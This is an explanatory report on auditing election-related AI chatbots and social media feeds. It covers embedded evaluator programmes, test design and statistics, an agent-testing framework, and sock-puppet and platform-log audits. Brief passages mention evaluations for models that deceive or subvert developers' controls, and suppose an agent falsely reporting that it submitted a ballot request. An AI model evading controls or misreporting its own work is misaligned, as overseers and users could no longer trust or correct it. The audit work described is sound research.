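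In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give evaluators "employee level" access, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose the nature of their access, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

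*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reported that, in negotiations, OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies regard as crucial secrets. Both companies disputed parts of this account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. Anthropic said its established evaluators decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to sign off on reports by new evaluators.

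In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four embedded assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, and its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, the models' raw reasoning and selected internal tests. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff and can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that are used only internally. But Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full text.

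Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz's commentary, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme does not meet the pledge. Apollo negotiated a longer stay, with six people for four months, and the right to publicly explain the limits of its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*).

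For elections, outsiders with less access still seem the better first choice. The most common questions, about wrong voting information and unequal treatment, can be answered from a model's outputs. A university in Warsaw or Bucharest can put thousands of questions to a chatbot in the local language and publish every answer. Another team can then repeat the test, which nobody can do with what an embedded evaluator saw on a company laptop.

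A small embedded team would be most useful for answering questions that outside auditors cannot. It could confirm that the outsiders' test accounts received the same model and instructions as ordinary voters, and it could run a probe on the model's activations in a secure room. If the outsiders found that the chatbot refused one party's requests more often, the team could look for the change that caused it. Companies might accept this more readily than giving the team wide-ranging access, because each task is narrow and the team needs to take away only the result.

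Neither Transluce's pilot nor Apollo's is designed for this. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and Apollo will look for models that subvert their developers' controls. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, during the French presidential campaign, but it will again cover OpenAI's internal tests and not what ChatGPT tells French voters.

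## Testing what chatbots tell voters

Anyone can test what ChatGPT tells French voters by asking it questions, but it is difficult to choose questions that voters would really ask, repeat them often enough and know the right answers. Several groups ran such tests in the United States before the midterm elections of November 2026 and found error rates ranging from zero to 36 percent. Much of that variation seems to come from which questions they asked and what they counted as an error.

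### Building the test

Test questions should come from voters or people who deal with them. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes a study by the group Innovating for the Public Good, which took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) consulted current and former election officials for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, their study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Autocomplete is only a partial guide to what voters ask chatbots, since people type a few words into a search box but may tell a chatbot their whole situation. Penn Mediated argues that automated monitoring has to mirror real conversations, and that researchers therefore need large studies of how people use chatbots.

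The auditor then writes variants that each differ in one respect, such as the wording, the language, the place or what the user says about her politics. Some variants should ask about a rule indirectly, because direct questions alone can make chatbots look more reliable than they are. Utah, for example, asks postal voters for a four-digit identification number, but a ballot without one still counts if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked chatbots about the number directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the number and only four explained the signature check.

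Researchers often question chatbots through an application programming interface (API), which lets software query a model thousands of times. Voters use an app or a website, where the company may add its own instructions, filters and election notices. The AI Democracy Projects (2024) tested models through APIs, and its teams voted on whether each answer was inaccurate, biased, incomplete or harmful. According to CBS News, Meta called the findings "meaningless" because they did not mirror how people use chatbots. Meta added that the testers had queried Llama 2, a model for developers, and that its public assistant mostly answered the same prompts by directing users to information from state election authorities. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* had acknowledged the limitation, but pointed out that voters also encounter these models through other companies' apps.

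Auditors can check whether API tests reflect what voters see in the app by putting some of the questions to both on the same days. Suppose that out of 300 such pairs, 30 answers are wrong only through the API and 12 only in the app. If the two were equally reliable, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1 percent of the time. The API results would then overstate the errors that voters see.

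Before looking at the chatbot's answers, the auditor compiles correct answers from official sources, including exceptions and recent court rulings. De la Fuente and colleagues sorted answers into four grades: accurate and complete, correct but missing something a voter needs, outdated, and wrong. Deciding what a voter needs takes judgement, so at least two people should grade each answer separately.

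The percentage of answers on which raters agree can be misleading when errors are rare. If two raters each pass 90 percent of answers at random, they will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two raters with the same pass rates agree on 90 percent of answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.44.

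A language model can do some of the grading, but people have to check enough of it. De la Fuente and colleagues had a model grade all 600 answers to leading questions, and analysts checked 5 percent of the grades, or about 30. Even if all of those had been right, the model's true error rate could have been nearly 10 percent.

Finally, the auditor saves each full answer with its links, date, location, account type and software version. Around 2 February 2026, during testing for States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), Google began replacing its written AI summaries on election questions with lists of links, though it sometimes switched back. The summaries averaged about 225 words, and the text around the links came to nine. Because the researchers had dated their records, they could report the two formats separately.

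### The first large tests, in 2024

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues queried 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and 22 prompt variations, making 12,606 combinations. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now obsolete, but the method is still useful.

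Some questions had answers that should not change during a campaign. If a chatbot's answers to these questions did change, the likely cause was a change to the model or the software around it. The researchers found both gradual drift and sudden jumps. Some jumps coincided with announced updates, while others had no known explanation.

All the models' answers changed to some degree when users described themselves, such as by saying "I am a Democrat". In the initial analysis, Gemini models' answers changed most, followed by Claude's and then GPT's. The models associated Donald Trump with words like "divisive" and "corrupt", and Kamala Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". Fortune (2025) reports that they associated Trump more strongly with "competent" and "trustworthy" after Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, though the switch may not have caused the change. Such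 associations are evidence of bias only when measured against a stated standard of neutrality.

Many models refused to predict the winner, so the researchers worked out implied predictions from the models' answers to questions about exit polls. Suppose a model predicts that 60 percent of Harris voters, 20 percent of Trump voters and 44 percent of all voters will name health care as their main concern. If h is Harris's share of the vote and there are only two candidates, then 60h + 20(1 − h) = 44, so h is 60 percent. In the study, the models' answers implied a Harris win on some exit-poll questions and a Trump win on others, so an auditor would have learned very little from one such question.

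In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) studied when ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot refuse to answer questions about elections. They tested the chatbots in ten languages on the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. Companies can train a model to avoid certain answers, or add a separate filter that stops the reply and displays a stock message. To find what triggered the filter, the researchers changed one element of a prompt at a time, such as "EU election" to "US election", and sent each version several times.

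Auditors have found major inconsistencies between chatbots' responses in different languages. They should report refusals separately from errors, because a refusal may withhold either a correct answer or a wrong one. They also need to test the public website, because a test through the API may miss a filter that exists only on the site.

*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were starting to answer questions about the midterms by September 2026. That made the accuracy of their answers more important.

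### Separating the model from the pages it finds

A chatbot with web search can give a wrong answer because it found a bad page or because it misread a good one. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, separated these causes by replacing live search with prepared passages from the voting advice tools Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash where parties stood on particular issues in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. Because the researchers knew what each model had received, they could rule out search as the source of an error.

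They then altered the passages in five ways. A panel of three other models answered yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it added unsupported claims, criticised the party or sounded more certain than the evidence supported. Each reply's score is the share of these checks it passed, as decided by the panel's majority vote.

| Passage given to the model | How the researchers made it | Average score, Germany |
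|---|---|---|
| Clear | Standardised the party's own explanation | 97 percent |
| Missing | Removed the relevant passage | 86 percent |
| Vague | Had a language model blur the position | 85 percent |
| Contradictory | Added a conflicting passage from the ideologically closest opposing party | 80 percent |
| Buried | Placed it among four similar but irrelevant passages | Within 1 point of clear |
| Swapped | Substituted the position of the ideologically farthest opposing party | Within 1 point of clear |

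The models had more trouble with inconclusive evidence than with distractions. They also tended to soften the parties' sharper language. Some failures changed when the researchers hid the party's name or asked for the answer in English, which suggests the models relied partly on what they had learned about each party in training.

Peters and colleagues cite earlier studies that found deviations of 25 to 54 percent from parties' official positions in systems that retrieved their own evidence or were already in public use. The contrast with the 97 percent score on clear passages suggests that retrieval causes many of the errors, although the studies used different models and measures.

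The swapped passages are a questionable test of whether a chatbot helps voters, because the scoring seems to favour a model that repeats the false position in a passage over one that corrects it.

Live tests can also help identify why an error occurs. In 2026, Arizona voters have five calendar days after Election Day to fix a problem with their signature. De la Fuente and colleagues found that every model except Gemini gave the older limit of five business days. When most models make the same mistake, the likely cause is that up-to-date information is hard to find. In Ohio, by contrast, the share of fully accurate answers ranged from 30 to 83 percent depending on the model, which suggests the models themselves caused the errors.

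### The tests before the 2026 midterms

Forum AI has experts judge chatbot answers, and it published results in May 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). The table compares these results with those of the three midterm studies already mentioned.

| Study | Test period | What it tested | Answers with factual errors or outdated information |
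|---|---|---|---|
| States United | January–February 2026 | ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries, 402 answers | 0 percent |
| Forum AI, as reported by Bloomberg Government | Published May 2026 | Four chatbots, over 3,100 questions on many news topics | Nearly 36 percent of election answers |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Six models, 900 answers on voting in each language | 12 percent in English, 18 percent in Spanish |
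| Innovating for the Public Good, as reported by Gardner | October 2026 | Seven AI products, a sample of answers on voting logistics | 13.9 percent |

States United mostly asked routine questions, such as when a state holds its primary. De la Fuente and colleagues chose ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so they expected more errors than in a typical state. Failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. In Forum AI's test, 90 percent of election answers failed when bias and poor choice of sources were counted too. States United found no factual errors, but ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9 percent of its answers about who was running for governor.

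In autumn 2025, States United found errors in 6.9 percent of Google's answers and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's. The drop in the later round may only partly reflect real improvement, because the two rounds used different sets of questions and states.

#### Seven products compared

By late October, the study that Gardner describes had collected 151,872 answers on 63 close races. It covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. In the October sample, 5.9 percent of answers about voting logistics could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or skipping a required step. Across all topics, 5.1 percent of answers contained a clear factual error.

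About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each product supplied an equal share of the sample, the other four averaged about 7 percent. The 13.9 percent figure is an average across all seven products, but few voters use them all, and it understates the rate for someone who uses only Claude.

De la Fuente and colleagues also found a large gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In English, 89 percent of GPT-5.5's answers were accurate and complete, against 64 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But grading only the text of answers leaves out the banner that Claude's app displays for election questions, which links to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service.

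Meta's 2024 objection also applies to much of this later work. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models through APIs and acknowledge that voters may see different answers. The objection applies less to States United's tests, which used the public versions of ChatGPT and Google.

Both studies that compared languages found worse results in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 71 percent of English answers accurate and complete, but 55 percent of Spanish ones, mostly because the Spanish answers left out more. Gardner found that 32 percent of Spanish voting questions led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

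The models were better at resisting false claims. In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, they refuted the false claims in about 90 percent of the leading questions in both languages. They did best on well-known claims of past fraud, which journalists had already checked, so they might do worse on a new local rumour.

Neither study provides much evidence about political balance. The study that Gardner describes used questions about common attacks on Democratic candidates in ten races, so it cannot show whether chatbots treat the two parties alike.

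#### The review of 3,000 voter guides

The Washington Post reviewed 3,000 voter guides it had requested from six chatbots and published its findings on 24 October, according to *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026). In a guide for a Missouri resident, ChatGPT included a Senate seat that was not up for election. The false information usually came from AI-generated websites.

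The chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48 percent of the time. Wilkins calls this the error rate, but it leaves out the wrong answers. When the chatbots did name a district, it was wrong 22 percent of the time, so they gave the wrong district for about 11 percent of addresses and the right one for about 41 percent. Wrong districts are more dangerous than missing ones, because a voter who gets no district knows to look elsewhere.

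It is unclear how many voters saw such mistakes. Wilkins cites a Pew survey in which 8 percent of American voters said they had used a chatbot for election information. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that an estimate commissioned by a Democratic-aligned firm put the number of political questions at 650,000 a week. The 5.9 percent figure does not apply to that total, because many political questions are not about how to vote.

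### How many answers are enough

For an error rate p measured on n independent answers, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If the 13.9 percent figure came from 1,000 independent answers, the margin would be 2.1 percentage points, so the true rate would probably lie between 11.8 and 16.0 percent.

Repeated answers to the same question are not independent. If a chatbot has the wrong deadline for Ohio, asking about it 20 times mostly produces the same mistake. With m repeats per question, the effective number of answers is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5 and 1,000 answers come from 50 questions asked 20 times each, they are equivalent to only about 95 independent answers, and the margin of error grows to about 7 points. Asking 500 questions twice each also produces 1,000 answers, but with a margin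 of about 2.6 points.

Auditors still need to repeat questions to catch occasional errors. A chatbot that gets a question wrong one time in five has about a 33 percent chance of answering it correctly five times in a row.

A chatbot that makes errors in about 1 percent of its answers can still give 300 independent answers without a mistake. States United found no errors in its 402 responses, but at least 79 of them were lists of links with no written claims to check, and the rest came from a short list of standard questions. Its result is therefore compatible with a true error rate of 1 percent or more.

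Rankings need similar caution. De la Fuente and colleagues had 150 English answers about voting from each model. GPT-5.5 scored 5 points higher than Gemini, but the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points if the answers are independent, so the data do not establish which of the two is better. The 25-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too large for chance to explain easily.

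Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. Comparing six parties in pairs takes 15 tests. If the chatbot treats all the parties alike and the tests are independent, there is a 54 percent chance that at least one difference will look significant at the usual 5 percent level. Holm's correction reduces this risk by setting a stricter standard, starting with the most striking result. Here, that result would count only if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in 300.

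### What single questions miss

Most of these tests asked each question in a new conversation, without any memory of the user. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude follow-up questions about the Los Angeles mayoral primary. She wanted to help stop a Republican candidate, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman. A test that asks one neutral question would not find this kind of advice. (Whether it changes votes is a matter for persuasion experiments.)

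Auditors can write a fixed series of follow-up questions, which other researchers can repeat, or have another model play the voter, which is more realistic but harder to reproduce. Either way, each answer affects later ones, so auditors have to count each whole conversation as one independent observation.

States United tried to test personalisation by comparing a private browser session with a Google account that had a history of reading election-sceptic material. But it collected all 79 answers from the sceptic account after Google had switched to lists of links, so it could not separate the effect of the account from that of the new format. Testing both in parallel from the start would have helped.

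Companies can also change a chatbot without announcing it, so a test from June may not describe the product that voters use in November. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) proposes continuous monitoring in response. Auditors could do this affordably by asking the chatbot a small set of questions with fixed answers every day, and rerunning the full test if several of the chatbot's answers changed at once.

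### Auditing agents

An AI agent uses tools, such as a search engine, to carry out a task in several steps. A harness is the software that connects the model to its tools, instructions and stored memories about the user. Outsiders can rarely see or control the whole harness of a commercial product. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) introduced TRACE, a framework in which researchers run the agent in their own open-source harness.

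The researcher first specifies a baseline, which consists of the model, its instructions, its tools and its stored memory of the user. Each experimental condition changes one of these. TRACE runs every condition repeatedly, in random order if the researcher chooses, and starts each run in a fresh workspace. It records everything the harness sends to the model and every tool the model uses. The researcher can also fix a tool's results in advance, so that differences in search results cannot explain differences in the answers.

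Hagar used TRACE to test whether an agent's memories about a user affect which sources it cites. Six OpenAI and Anthropic models answered five questions about the midterms, such as whether fraud was likely to decide them. Each question came with the same ten search results: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one article promoting a false claim or conspiracy theory. The agent had either no memory of the user or one of nine short memories, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." Hagar ran each combination of model, question, and memory condition ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs.

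A memory that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. The Republican memory shifted citations to the right by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in one of every five answers. The Democratic memory had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. A memory that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect, so the shifts came from the content of the memories.

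Another memory described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. This memory made the models 6.3 percentage points more likely to cite the false or conspiratorial article. The increase was largest for Claude Opus 5.5, from 24 to 54 percent of answers, while OpenAI's models never cited these articles. A model can cite an article without endorsing it, and this was the only main effect that did not hold up across all of Hagar's checks. The result also depends on only five articles, one for each question.

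Even without a memory, the first three citations leaned left for all six models, although the search results contained equal numbers of left- and right-leaning publishers. This does not show whether the cause was political bias or something else, such as a tendency to cite more reliable articles.

TRACE shows how a memory can affect a model, but not how ChatGPT's own memory system affects its users. An auditor appointed under the Digital Services Act could ask OpenAI for a test environment and run the same comparisons on the real product.

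Hagar's agents only searched and answered questions. To audit an agent that acts for a voter, researchers could build a mock election website and ask the agent to request a postal ballot. They would check the submitted form as well as the agent's reply, because the agent might say it had sent the request when the form never went through.

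## Measuring what feeds and search results show people

People see posts in a feed without typing a question. Two neighbours who open TikTok at the same moment see different videos, and neither can see the other's. To find out whether voters see more of one party than another, an auditor needs records of what appeared on many people's screens, or a convincing substitute for them.

### Sock puppets

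A sock puppet is an automated or staged account that researchers use to record what a service shows a given kind of user. Researchers create accounts that differ in one respect, such as which party's videos the accounts watch, and train each feed by playing those videos. They should check that the training worked before they record results. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes this check for 25 accounts trained on left-leaning or right-leaning videos. The researchers had to collect about 60 recommendations per account without playing them, because playing a video could have changed what TikTok recommended next.

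If the accounts differ in only one respect, that difference explains any consistent gap between their feeds. The usual weakness is that the accounts do not behave like people. *AutoLike* (2025) cites an analysis of real-world TikTok data in which the app personalised 30 to 50 percent of videos, and likes and follows had the largest effect. A bot that only watches videos will miss much of this personalisation.

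Search results are easier to audit than feeds because the auditor chooses the query. The auditor runs the same search at the same moment from accounts with different histories and compares the top ten results. Even identical accounts may get slightly different results, so the auditor also needs a duplicate of each account to measure that variation. If duplicates differ in one result out of ten, and accounts with opposite political histories differ in three, personalisation probably explains about two of the three. The choice of queries also matters a great deal, because someone who searches for "immigration crime" and someone who searches for "asylum rights" will get different pages even from an engine that has no data about them.

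### TikTok and X during the 2024 American election

For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) set up 21 new accounts every week for 27 weeks, each on its own phone. The phones appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, each partisan account watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, and for the next six days it watched whatever TikTok recommended. Three language models then classified the videos by majority vote, using transcripts, which were available for 26.2 percent of the recommendations.

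Republican accounts received about 11.5 percent more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more content favouring the other side than Republican accounts did, and most of it attacked Democrats. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos 14.2 percent of the time, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos 5.8 percent of the time.

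The team attempted 567 runs but could use 323, because TikTok detected some of the bots and others lost their connection. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that the Texas phones were offline for weeks in late July and August, just after Joe Biden left the race. A more serious problem is that eight of the 12 Democratic training channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators, so TikTok may have learned that one group liked politicians and the other liked influencers. The accounts were also at most a week old, so the results are weak evidence of what people who have used the app for years see.

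In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) examined which accounts X promotes to users who do not follow them. Such accounts supplied about half of a typical feed. The researchers ran 120 sock puppets in four equal groups, which followed left-leaning accounts, right-leaning accounts, a balanced mix or nobody, and collected 9.79 million posts between 2 October and 19 November 2024. Among the 20 accounts that X showed most to the puppets following nobody, right-leaning ones received 30.2 percent of the exposure and left-leaning ones 12.9 percent. The partisan puppets saw more of their own side, and less of the other, than the balanced puppets did.

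These exposure figures give more weight to posts near the top of the feed. For the puppets following nobody, a post in 100th place counted about 30 percent as much as one in first place. The researchers chose this weighting because a fifth of a creator's videos on TikTok or YouTube typically get over 70 percent of the views, and they assumed that the top fifth of a feed gets a similar share of attention. Measurements of how people actually scroll could change the exposure figures.

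None of the sock-puppet accounts on X clicked, liked or replied, and none followed non-political accounts, such as those of football clubs or friends. Ye and colleagues ruled out interactions because they create feedback loops, and non-political follows because they could have blurred the comparison. The study is therefore good evidence about how X treated new accounts with purely political interests, but weaker evidence about how it treated ordinary voters.

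### Records from real users

In data donation, researchers study real users instead of invented ones, using platform records that the users send them. They also use a short survey to collect each donor's age, region and party preference. The records can show what these people saw, although a platform's file may list the videos someone watched but omit those they scrolled past.

The auditor can use the survey to correct for some differences between donors and other voters. Suppose 70 percent of donors support one party, compared with 40 percent of voters. That party's posts make up 50 percent of the political posts its supporters see and 10 percent of those everyone else sees. The average across donors is 38 percent. Reweighting the donors to match the electorate's party preferences lowers the average to 26 percent. This does not correct for traits the survey missed.

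A volunteer can install a browser extension that records the feed as it appears, saving each post with its position, the time and perhaps how long it stayed on screen. This gives the auditor evidence of ranking that a donated file may lack, and it preserves posts that their authors or the platform later delete. But an extension usually cannot record what appears in a phone app, so it misses most of what a heavy TikTok user watches. It can also stop working without warning when the platform redesigns its pages, so the auditor should check every day that records are still arriving.

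### Sampling from platform logs

A platform's exposure logs cover everyone who used it, so a random sample from them should be more representative than data collected by bots or volunteers. The auditor defines the population, grades each item and draws conclusions from the sample. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Doing Audits Right* how much those conclusions depend on how the auditor selects the sample.

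An auditor who wants to know whether a filter wrongly deletes one party's posts needs a sample of what people tried to publish, taken before moderation, because a later sample contains only what users could still see. Outsiders can normally collect only posts that are still public, and fewer remain as time passes. Sekwenz and colleagues cite research finding that about 2 percent of posts become unavailable each month over the first year and a half. A researcher who starts collecting six months after a vote would have lost roughly 12 percent, probably including many of the worst posts.

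Random sampling measures how common a problem is, while targeted sampling is better at finding rare but serious cases. TikTok's first risk assessment described targeted sampling for elections, focused on top-rated videos and high-priority events. This is a sensible way to find a viral lie about polling stations, but it cannot measure what share of all political videos are false. Snapchat took a random sample every day and reported a 5 percent margin of error. If that means five percentage points, the sample would be too small to detect a rise in false voting claims from 0.5 to 1.5 percent of posts.

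The auditor also has to decide whether to sample posts or views. Suppose 1,000 posts mention an election and ten of them are false. Each false post gets 50,000 views and each of the others gets 500. In a random sample of posts, about 1 percent would be false, but false posts account for about half of all views. To measure exposure, the auditor should sample views, or select posts with probability proportional to their views.

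Sekwenz and colleagues find no universal definition of a representative sample. The audit rules instead require auditors to justify their sample size and method. For an election risk in one country, the population sampled should at least cover content views during the campaign by people who can vote there, including citizens abroad. The language of the content is harder to define, because a single TikTok video can combine German text, spoken French and English hashtags.

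A simple random sample includes very few items from small groups. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that about 9.7 percent of the posts shown to one TikTok sock puppet during the 2025 German campaign were political, although the account followed parties and political media. If the share were the same in Romania and 6 percent of views were of Hungarian-language videos, a random sample of 10,000 views would contain only about 58 views of political videos in Hungarian. Stratified sampling solves this by drawing a separate sample for each language, region or week, then weighting the results to match their true shares.

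Actual audits have used much smaller samples. Sekwenz and colleagues compared 19 early reports by platforms and their auditors. EY typically tested 25 items from sets of more than 250, and added at least 15 if it found an exception. If 5 percent of a platform's moderation decisions were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain no errors 28 percent of the time, and EY would have had no reason to test more. Samples of this size are common for checking that a procedure exists and works, but they cannot measure what millions of voters saw.

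### Published code

Platforms occasionally publish part of the software behind a feed. An auditor can read it for rules that treat particular accounts or topics differently, and then check whether the company runs the same version. A line of code that boosted one politician's posts would be strong evidence of unequal treatment, and would explain it more directly than sampling could.

In 2023 Twitter, now X, published part of its recommendation code. According to Ye and colleagues, the software finds posts by strangers through networks of follows and engagement. A neural network with about 48 million parameters then scores them on thousands of features, and further rules and filters adjust the result. Nobody can calculate what a given voter will see from such code without the learned parameters and each user's data. The published code also goes out of date. Posts by strangers rose from 37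 percent of the feed in 2023 to about 50 percent by the 2024 election.

### Amplification and its baselines

An amplification ratio is a party's share of the political posts that a feed recommends, divided by its share of a baseline pool. A ratio above 1 means the party has a larger share of the recommended posts than of the baseline pool.

In an invented example, an auditor records 2,000 political posts in the feeds of a representative group of users. The Harbour Party published 660 of them, or 33 percent.

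| Baseline | Harbour's share of the baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts, in time order | 44 percent | 33 / 44 = 0.75 |
| Candidate pool: the posts the software considered for ranking | 22 percent | 33 / 22 = 1.50 |
| All public political posts in the country | 30 percent | 33 / 30 = 1.10 |

Using the same 2,000 posts, Harbour could complain that the feed cuts its visibility by a quarter compared with a time-ordered feed, and its rivals could use a different baseline to complain that the feed raises it by half. The time-ordered baseline is high because Harbour's candidates post all day and its supporters follow many of them. It shows what users would see if they switched the ranking off, but it also favours any party that posts very frequently.

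Using the candidate pool as the baseline can mislead because it isolates the last step of the process. Harbour published 30 percent of all political posts, but the software's first selection reduced its share to 22 percent, a ratio of 0.73. The ranking then multiplied that share by 1.5, which brought it to 33 percent, or 1.1 times Harbour's share of all political posts. An auditor who saw only the ranking would accuse the feed of strongly favouring Harbour, even though the party ends up close to its original share. The step-by-step calculation is the most useful because it shows engineers where to look, but it needs data from inside the company.

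Posts by strangers have no time-ordered baseline, since the user never asked to see those accounts. Ye and colleagues therefore compared their partisan puppets with the balanced ones. For each recommended account, they calculated its weighted appearances per 1,000 posts in each group's feeds, E, and then:

amplification = (E(left) + 1) / (E(balanced) + 1) − 1

Adding 1 stops rarely shown accounts from producing huge ratios, but it also means that an account whose exposure doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 scores only 9 percent. The comparison also treats the balanced feed as neutral, although X's software ranked that feed too.

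An earlier version of the same study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), tested the TikTok result against 48 baselines by calculating what simpler feeds would have shown, such as one that recommended videos in proportion to their likes. Most of these feeds would have leaned Democratic, and none leaned as Republican as the real one. But all 48 used publicly visible data, and TikTok may rank videos by signals that only the company can see. The study therefore shows a skew that popularity does not explain, but it does not show that anyone intended it.

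### Romania's annulled vote

Călin Georgescu, a pro-Russian outsider, was the surprise of the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. The constitutional court later annulled the election. Fortune (2024) reported that declassified intelligence documents alleged "massive" promotion on social media. Ibrahim and colleagues cite researchers who had identified thousands of bot-like accounts boosting the campaign. There was also evidence of paid influencers.

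The European Commission asked TikTok for information on 29 November, ordered it to retain data on 5 December and opened formal proceedings on 17 December, according to DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections*. The investigation covers the manipulation of TikTok's recommender system and its policies on paid political content. It also covers whether TikTok addressed the regional and linguistic aspects of national elections, according to The Diplomat Bucharest's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024).

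Bots and paid influencers are good evidence that someone tried to manipulate the feed, but they do not show how much the attempt changed what people saw. Thousands of fake accounts might have caused the software to show Georgescu to millions of people, or they might mostly have watched each other's videos while his reach came from real popularity. To tell the difference, an auditor would take the exposure logs, remove views by suspected bots, and separate views that came from recommendations from those that came from searches and follows. The auditor could then rerun the ranking without the fake likes and see how much of Georgescu's reach disappeared. A sock puppet created today cannot reproduce the feed of November 2024, so this test depends on what data TikTok still had when it was ordered to retain it, 11 days after the vote.

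In September 2026 Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's special committee on the European Democracy Shield, urged the Commission to publish its findings on Romania's annulled election (Digi24, *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor*, 2026). The Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence in October (DailyBusiness.ro, *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România*, 2026). Nearly two years after the vote, the public had no official measurement of what TikTok's feed had shown people.

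### Banned political ads in Hungary

By October 2025, Google and Meta had stopped accepting political ads in the EU rather than comply with a new transparency law. TikTok had banned them worldwide in 2019. Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026 tested how well the platforms enforced these bans. *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) compiles the results of reports that two monitoring groups, Political Capital and Lakmusz, sent to the platforms.

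| Platform | What the monitors reported | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (Political Capital) | 1,739 items | 73 percent, but 61 percent for ads |
| Meta (Lakmusz) | 86 links | 77 percent |
| Google | 15 ads | None |
| TikTok | 105 accounts | None |

Google did not reply to the reports, although Meta had removed nearly identical ads. TikTok said it found no violations but did not explain how it had checked. The percentages in the table cover only ads that the monitors found and reported, so Meta may have stopped much less than 61 percent of all the political ads that advertisers tried to run.

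The researchers also followed four Facebook pages that ran 662 ads with AI-generated videos, all aimed at a single constituency with about 76,000 voters. One page, whose name means "Dog Adventures", promoted a small opposition party while attacking the candidate of TISZA, the main opposition party. The small party denied any connection to the page. Meta classified all 121 of the page's ads as political and repeatedly removed them. But in 96 percent of cases, the operators relaunched the same video the day an ad ended or the day after, and the page had at least one ad running every day for 50 days.

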